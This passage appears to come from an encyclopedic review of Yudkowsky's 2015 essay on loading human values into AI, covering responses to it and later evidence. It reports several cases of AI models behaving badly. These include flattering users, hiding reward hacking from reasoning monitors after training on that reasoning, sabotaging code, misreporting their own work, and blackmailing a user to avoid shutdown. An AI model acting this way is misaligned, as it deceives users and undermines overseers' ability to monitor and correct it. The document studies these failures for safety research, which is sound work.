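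The calculation also assumes that the happiness rule is among the candidates. If the designers left out the right rule, the machine will grow confident in a wrong one and see less reason to ask. It may also misinterpret people's behavior. Someone who smokes while trying to quit is not following a single consistent reward function, and a machine that assumes otherwise might keep buying cigarettes. Russell acknowledged that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and that values vary from place to place. He also said that nobody yet understood how much more harm small errors in a machine's values might cause as its decision-making improved.

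The economic incentive is the weakest of Russell's five reasons. Companies have to fix faults that customers notice, but the AI in Yudkowsky's story pleases everyone until it is too powerful to correct. The cautious machine is a better answer to that story than anything in Yudkowsky's essay. But Russell said only that it "ought to be possible" to build one, which doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's statement that nobody had proposed a full solution.

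The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2015) said less about method. *I Think, Therefore AI* called designing human values into thinking machines "a hard design problem" and compared the machines to corporations and governments, which people set up to serve them but which developed goals of their own. Nobody fully controls these organizations, yet they help to feed seven billion people. Hillis expected thinking machines to be similar, "only more so". His view leaves room for a machine that has somewhat wrong values but still does more good than harm. Yudkowsky's choice between a flourishing civilization and paperclips leaves out that possibility. But organizations consist of people and depend on their cooperation, which limits how far their goals can drift from human ones, and a superintelligence might not have that limit.

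### Whether there will be only one chance

Yudkowsky feared that people might get only one try, but Pinker expected "plenty of time for feedback from incremental implementations", with people making adjustments at every stage. He thought the common sense that produced safe food processors and table saws would be enough. That is reasonable for faults that show up early, but a capable AI, unlike a table saw, might behave better while it is being watched.

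The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich examined one way in which people might lose the chance to make corrections. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, argued that a runaway growth in machine intelligence could not happen by accident. A system would have to repeat four steps:

1. run experiments on the world
2. discover new structure that makes hard computations easier
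3. design new computing devices and algorithms that use it
4. give those devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the process

Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous, and proposed limiting the resources that an automated design system can give to its "offspring". Some people had objected that a devious system could talk its way past such limits. He thought that this made great science fiction but that the limits are easy to impose in practice, since engineers restrict new devices and algorithms every day when they test them.

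His proposal gives people a definite place to intervene, but they would have to maintain the limits even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Omohundro expected military and economic arms races to create "tremendous pressure" for rapid development. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, in an answer that MIRI excerpted, thought every large company and government would have to use generally intelligent machines or risk extinction. Yudkowsky's scenario also requires only that a machine become capable enough, by any route, to do something its trainers never tested, whether or not it builds other machines.

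Omohundro himself thought it would be possible to control powerful AI, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. His example was a 500-bit cryptographic key, which has about 3 × 10^150 possible values. By his account, a quantum computer the size of the universe could not have found such a key in the time since the Big Bang. This is a useful check on Yudkowsky's claim that a very capable agent will probably get what it wants. But an AI that can't guess a key might still trick someone into handing it over, and Omohundro called existing computer infrastructure "woefully inadequate".

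In *The Odds On AI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2015) gave general-purpose AI about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and about 10% within thirty, but the prospect still alarmed him. He thought the first version would quite probably be "insane". Evolution had tested human minds into relative stability over a very long time, while AI researchers would be joining together opaque components that barely worked with one another.

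Aguirre's fear is in one respect less bleak than Yudkowsky's. An unstable machine is likely to fail visibly, and Aguirre thought progress might stall near the human level until researchers found a stable design. That would give them some of the feedback Pinker expected. But Aguirre also thought an unstable machine might work well enough to improve itself, and the resulting superintelligence could be badly flawed yet very effective.

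He would not accept even 99% confidence that things would go well. He wrote that nobody would have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, if there had been a 1% chance that it would make black holes that consumed the world. By his own figures, even a 1% risk from general AI implies a large expected loss. A 10% chance that general AI arrives within thirty years, multiplied by a 1% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, is one in a thousand. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly seven billion people then alive, the expected loss would be seven million lives.

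### Whether to start work in 2015

Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, thought there was little information about when superintelligence would arrive, and conceded that there might be "some easy solution" to controlling it or that things might work out with no special effort. He still wanted to expand the "tiny but burgeoning" field of research on control, partly to make progress and partly to recruit talented people who would be in place once the problem became clearer. Recruiting them partly addresses Yudkowsky's difficulty that nobody could yet test a solution, because training researchers is useful even if their first ideas are wrong.

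Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, also urged people to begin the research at once, because it was hard and required several disciplines to work together. He reported that most of the AI researchers at a recent conference on the future of AI put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50%. Researchers who attend such a conference may take the prospect more seriously than their colleagues do. But MIRI's post on Brooks and Searle cites a 2013 survey of the field's most cited authors. Their median estimate was a 50% chance by 2050 of AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. MIRI added that a distant date would be little comfort if making such an AI safe took even longer.

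Dylan Evans, an author and the founder of Projection Point, thought all this was a waste of money. In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) accused people who worry about unfriendly AI of falling for "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with twice the money. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a trillion. If the mugger promises a quadrillion dollars' worth of benefits, the expected payoff is 10^–12 × 10^15 = $1,000, so by the expected-utility rule, Pascal should hand over the wallet, even though the mugger has given him no evidence for the promise.

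Evans thought advocates of AI safety were doing the same thing when they counted billions of imaginary future people, each living for billions of years. Yudkowsky's essay is somewhat open to this criticism. It begins with the value at stake, later calls the problem's importance "literally maximal", and never gives a probability that superintelligence will be built. But its argument doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky says that value loading is likely to be difficult and that a superintelligence would probably get what it wants. Aguirre called his own estimate of 10% unusually low, and even that is far higher than one in a trillion.

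Evans makes a stronger point when he mentions the small chance of preventing a disaster. If a research program costing a few million dollars removed one hundredth of the one-in-a-thousand risk calculated from Aguirre's figures, it would save 70,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone not yet born. A one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a disaster is small, but aircraft engineers work to prevent failures much less likely than that. The one hundredth is an invented figure, though. In 2015 nobody had good evidence about how much early research would help, and Yudkowsky offered no estimate.

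Evans also suggested that the people who held this worry found it flattering and that some of them made their living from it. He noted that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had declined to endorse any of their organizations. Yudkowsky worked for one of these organizations, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't show that it is wrong.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on a standard AI textbook, took a more moderate position. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) agreed that if people describe the wrong desires to a machine, they "get the wrong results", but he thought this was true of every complex system. He gave the example of the US Constitution, whose framers made an error in specifying what Americans wanted. Correcting it with the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery,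 took over 600,000 lives. Americans were still able to correct that error, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about one that would leave nobody able to correct it.

Norvig also doubted that intelligence is a "monolithic superpower". He had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and suspected that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. He considered unemployment and inequality the most serious concern about future AI.

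Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), who founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, took safety seriously but saw no emergency. They wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that human-level AI was not just around the corner and would take "a generation of talented researchers". They expected the delay to give the field time to deal with "subtle safety and ethical questions". This is compatible with Bostrom's advice, because someone would still have to use the extra time for it to help.

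### Reception in 2015

Yudkowsky's essay attracted little notice in the press. In January, Edge collected excerpts from the coverage on its question page. They mention Pinker, Norvig, Bostrom and many others, but not Yudkowsky.

On 1 November 2015, MIRI published a guide to the collection, which by then filled a 541-page book. It excerpted the 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers, with a note that other fields were relevant too. Three of the contributors, Omohundro, Russell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were MIRI advisors, and Yudkowsky worked there. The selection also included skeptics. Brooks called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", and the AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that people could not build anything worth fearing. The excerpt from Yudkowsky covers Hume and the paperclips but omits the smiley-faces, so anyone who read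 only the guide would have missed his reason for thinking value loading difficult. The Future of Life Institute reposted the guide on 20 November as Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015).

The mathematician Olle Häggström, whose argument about objective moral truths Dung later examined, reviewed the book in December 2015 after reading fewer than half of its essays. He quoted Yudkowsky's essay at length as an example of how much a contributor could convey so briefly, and he regarded Yudkowsky as one of the most important thinkers on the future of AI. He was disappointed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had likened the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend and then changed the subject without arguing the point.

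## How the argument has held up since 2015

In 2015, Yudkowsky warned about a hypothetical AI that learned what people value from labeled examples. Companies now train chatbots in roughly that way, so researchers can check parts of his argument against real systems.

### Learning from human ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is a measurable proxy for what people want, and it serves the same purpose as the happiness recognizer that Hibbard proposed in 2001.

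Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization pushes such a score very high. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models on 90% of them. They could then optimize against a proxy and score the results with the gold model.

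They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ π(*y*) × log[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)],

where π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) is the probability after optimization. With *d* as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

- Picking the best of *n* answers: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

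The constants α and β depend on the proxy, including its size and how much data it was trained on. In both formulas the true score rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. For best-of-*n*, the peak comes at *d* = α/(2β).

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values). For best-of-*n*, KL equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | True score |
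|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 trillion | 5.16 | −0.17 |

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that the answer the proxy scores highest out of a trillion is worse than one picked at random. Nobody has run a search that large, but after they chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

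Simple random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true score would rise by half as much as the proxy's score instead of falling. Either the errors had a different distribution, or the search was finding answers that the proxy systematically overrated, as the rule "smile shapes exist" overrates smiley-faces.

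One result fits Yudkowsky's story less well. His trouble starts when the AI becomes smarter, but a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Both models are tiny by current standards and could only write text, so the result is weak evidence about a machine that can invent new technology.

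More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true quality anyone can gain from *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K*. The gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Developers can also use the formula to estimate roughly when to stop increasing *K*, since pushing it far beyond log *M* adds risk and no benefit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The proof treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so it leaves out what a learner might gain by understanding why people prefer one answer to another.

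### Flattery and hidden shortcuts

OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

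A thumbs-up is like a smile. It usually accompanies a good answer, but flattery can also produce it. The method seemed to work in early tests. The case is closer to the euphoric drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 message than to the smiley-faces, because the model was still pleasing real people rather than bypassing them. The outcome also differs from Yudkowsky's, because users complained within days and OpenAI could restore the old version.

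In October 2026, Google described a failure that was harder to see. Developers often let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and they read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

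Here the proxy was the model's admission that it had taken a shortcut. Training removed the admissions but not the shortcuts, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior got worse. That is the most worrying feature of the smiley-face story, and it appeared without a superintelligence. But this was a small run that fed into no released model, and the figures don't show that the model meant to hide anything. Google also had a similar run for comparison, in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

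### Whether a superintelligence would know better

Hibbard had objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley-face from a person. Richard Loosemore developed the same objection at greater length in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015). He argued that a superintelligence would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have blurred edges and it has to cut long calculations short. If its makers protested that a plan obviously resulted from a programming mistake, their protest would be overwhelming evidence of an error. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, an assumption Loosemore named the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thought that a machine with such a contradiction in its design would have made serious mistakes throughout its development and never become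 superintelligent.

One reader replied in a comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, that the doctrine is indeed crazy but that Yudkowsky never believed it. Yudkowsky expects the AI to hear the protests and update its beliefs. Another reader imagined programmers who write a rule called B001, thinking it describes benevolence, when they really mean B002. The AI can correctly learn this and still have no reason to switch, because the programmers told it to maximize B001. This answers Loosemore's main argument, because the programmers made the mistake and the AI's reasoning contains no error for it to correct.

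Loosemore's argument about safeguards was stronger. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve of everything. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to check with people before acting would rewire them without checking first. Yudkowsky's warning holds if the AI treats approval as a quantity to maximize, but it is much weaker if the AI may not act without approval. The designers would still need the AI to describe its plans honestly, since people might approve a "molecular factory" without realizing what it would make.

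Loosemore blamed the whole scenario on an outdated picture of AI as a logic engine with an explicit list of goals. He favored systems in which many small elements together find the state that best satisfies many weak constraints, as he thought human brains do, and he predicted that such systems would be "inherently stable". Today's language models are much closer to that design than to a logic engine, and they handle context well. But GPT-4o and the model in Google's training run were also systems of this kind, and a badly chosen reward still led to unwanted behavior in both.

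### Knowing and caring

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepted that nobody at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He disputed the claim by MIRI's writers that what he called value identification is hard. This means producing an explicit function that people can consult and that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instructions left out most of what Mickey cares about. Soares called this a pretty realistic picture of AI.

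OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also quoted one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who conceded that neither of them had predicted such good language skills so early.

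Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will "thumbs-up or thumbs-down". The hard part, he said, was getting something into an AI's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it means far more has to get through that unreliable step intact. Someone on his side compared consulting GPT-4 to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which nobody would call progress on alignment. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas engineers can build a language model into the system that makes the decision.

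The essay's definition supports Yudkowsky's account of what he meant. He describes value loading as building superintelligences that "want" good outcomes, and his argument from Hume depends on the difference between wanting and believing. But his only example of the difficulty is a failure of value identification. The AI in the smiley-face story cares completely about what it has learned, and things go wrong because it learned the wrong rule from the labels. Barnett's reading fits this example better. The example is also dated in one respect, because a modern language model can readily explain why nobody wants a universe of smiley-faces.

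The results of Gao and colleagues point to a problem with Barnett's remedy. Once engineers connect a language model's moral judgment to a powerful optimizer, that judgment becomes a reward model. Its good record on ordinary outcomes is weak evidence of how it would rate the strangest outcomes the optimizer could find. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, made a similar point. He thought current models do care about people's preferences, but that it is difficult to get powerful AIs to care robustly. Such an AI would have to aim for more than people's approval, and its values would have to survive far stronger optimization. He said he would change his mind if there were models that nobody could talk out of their safety rules, even without extra filters. Asking whether a model cares robustly is more useful than asking whether it "really" cares, because experiments can provide evidence about robustness.

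de Font-Reaulx strengthens Barnett's half of the case. He calls the difficulty of predicting what people value in situations they have never faced the value generalization problem, and points out that people solve it all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. People can work this out because they value many things for the sake of others. In his formula, the value of an outcome is whatever value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −100 to someone, and that a vaccine lowers the risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6, even if the person sees nothing good in the injection itself.

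By the same formula, a manufactured smile shape that makes nobody happier has no value. But de Font-Reaulx assumes that the AI already has the goal of maximizing the human values it infers, so he leaves the problem of making it adopt those values unsolved.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) doubts that language models can so easily know human values without caring about them. He compares the smiley-face story to the legend of King Midas, who wished for gold and forgot that he also needed to eat. He agrees with Hibbard and Loosemore that mistaking smileys for happiness is hardly intelligent, but he considers the underlying problem real, since even someone buying a household product weighs more criteria than anyone could list or score. In his view, language models avoid this problem by absorbing human values from text along with human knowledge,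 so the separation of intelligence from goals "does not apply to them".

GPT-4o is a problem for this view. It was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a good deal about the vice of flattery, yet one added reward was enough to make it flatter users. Language models may well start out with something like human values, but further training by developers can change which of those values they act on.

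### What researchers can now test

Yudkowsky's complaint in 2015 that nobody could test solutions no longer holds for several of the difficulties he foresaw. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) present case studies of leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. A year earlier, they had reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers can now change a model's training, run the same scenario again and see whether the behavior goes away.

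This is some of the feedback that Pinker had expected gradual progress to provide. The cause of the failures is less clear. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without any sign in their written reasoning that they planned to. A typical line of reasoning just introduces a summary of the model's work. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. That could point to a general habit of bluffing rather than a hidden goal, and the two might need different remedies.

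Researchers still cannot test the last step of the smiley-face story, in which a system behaves well because it is too weak to do anything else. By definition, a model caught sabotaging code is not yet such a system. Google's figures are also a warning, because training against the visible signs of a fault can leave researchers fewer signs to find.

### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic since the essay, although he now asks for much less than the diverse civilization he hoped for then. In a later post on "AGI ruin", which Barnett quotes, he wrote that current techniques could not even produce an AI that would reliably refrain from killing everyone, and that he was no longer talking about perfect goals or exact human values.

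In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a literal prediction about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They argue that developers grow modern AIs by adjusting billions of numbers and never write the goals down, so training for one goal can produce an AI with a different one. Evolution, for instance, gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans later invented sweeteners that supply none. In the 2015 essay Yudkowsky had written that "we get what we programmed", so the danger he described was a badly chosen goal. By 2025 he thought that developers could not reliably give an AI even a well-chosen goal.

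Yudkowsky still declines to say when superintelligence will arrive, but he no longer expects researchers to solve the problem in time, as he hoped in the essay. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, so calls for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

Heylighen mentions the book as the starkest statement of a fear he considers misplaced. Living things want to survive because they have to keep maintaining themselves or die, and natural selection has built that need into them. Language models have no such need, and their goals come from users' requests. He therefore expects no drive toward self-preservation or domination, and thinks the main task is to get models to intelligently apply the values they have learned. He also argues that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world, and he thinks this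 rules out the argument that almost any goal leads to the same dangerous intermediate goals.

He is probably right that a language model has no survival instinct, but the blackmail experiments that Lynch and colleagues describe did not depend on one. A model pursuing a user's goal doesn't need a complete utility function to infer that it can't finish the task if someone switches it off.
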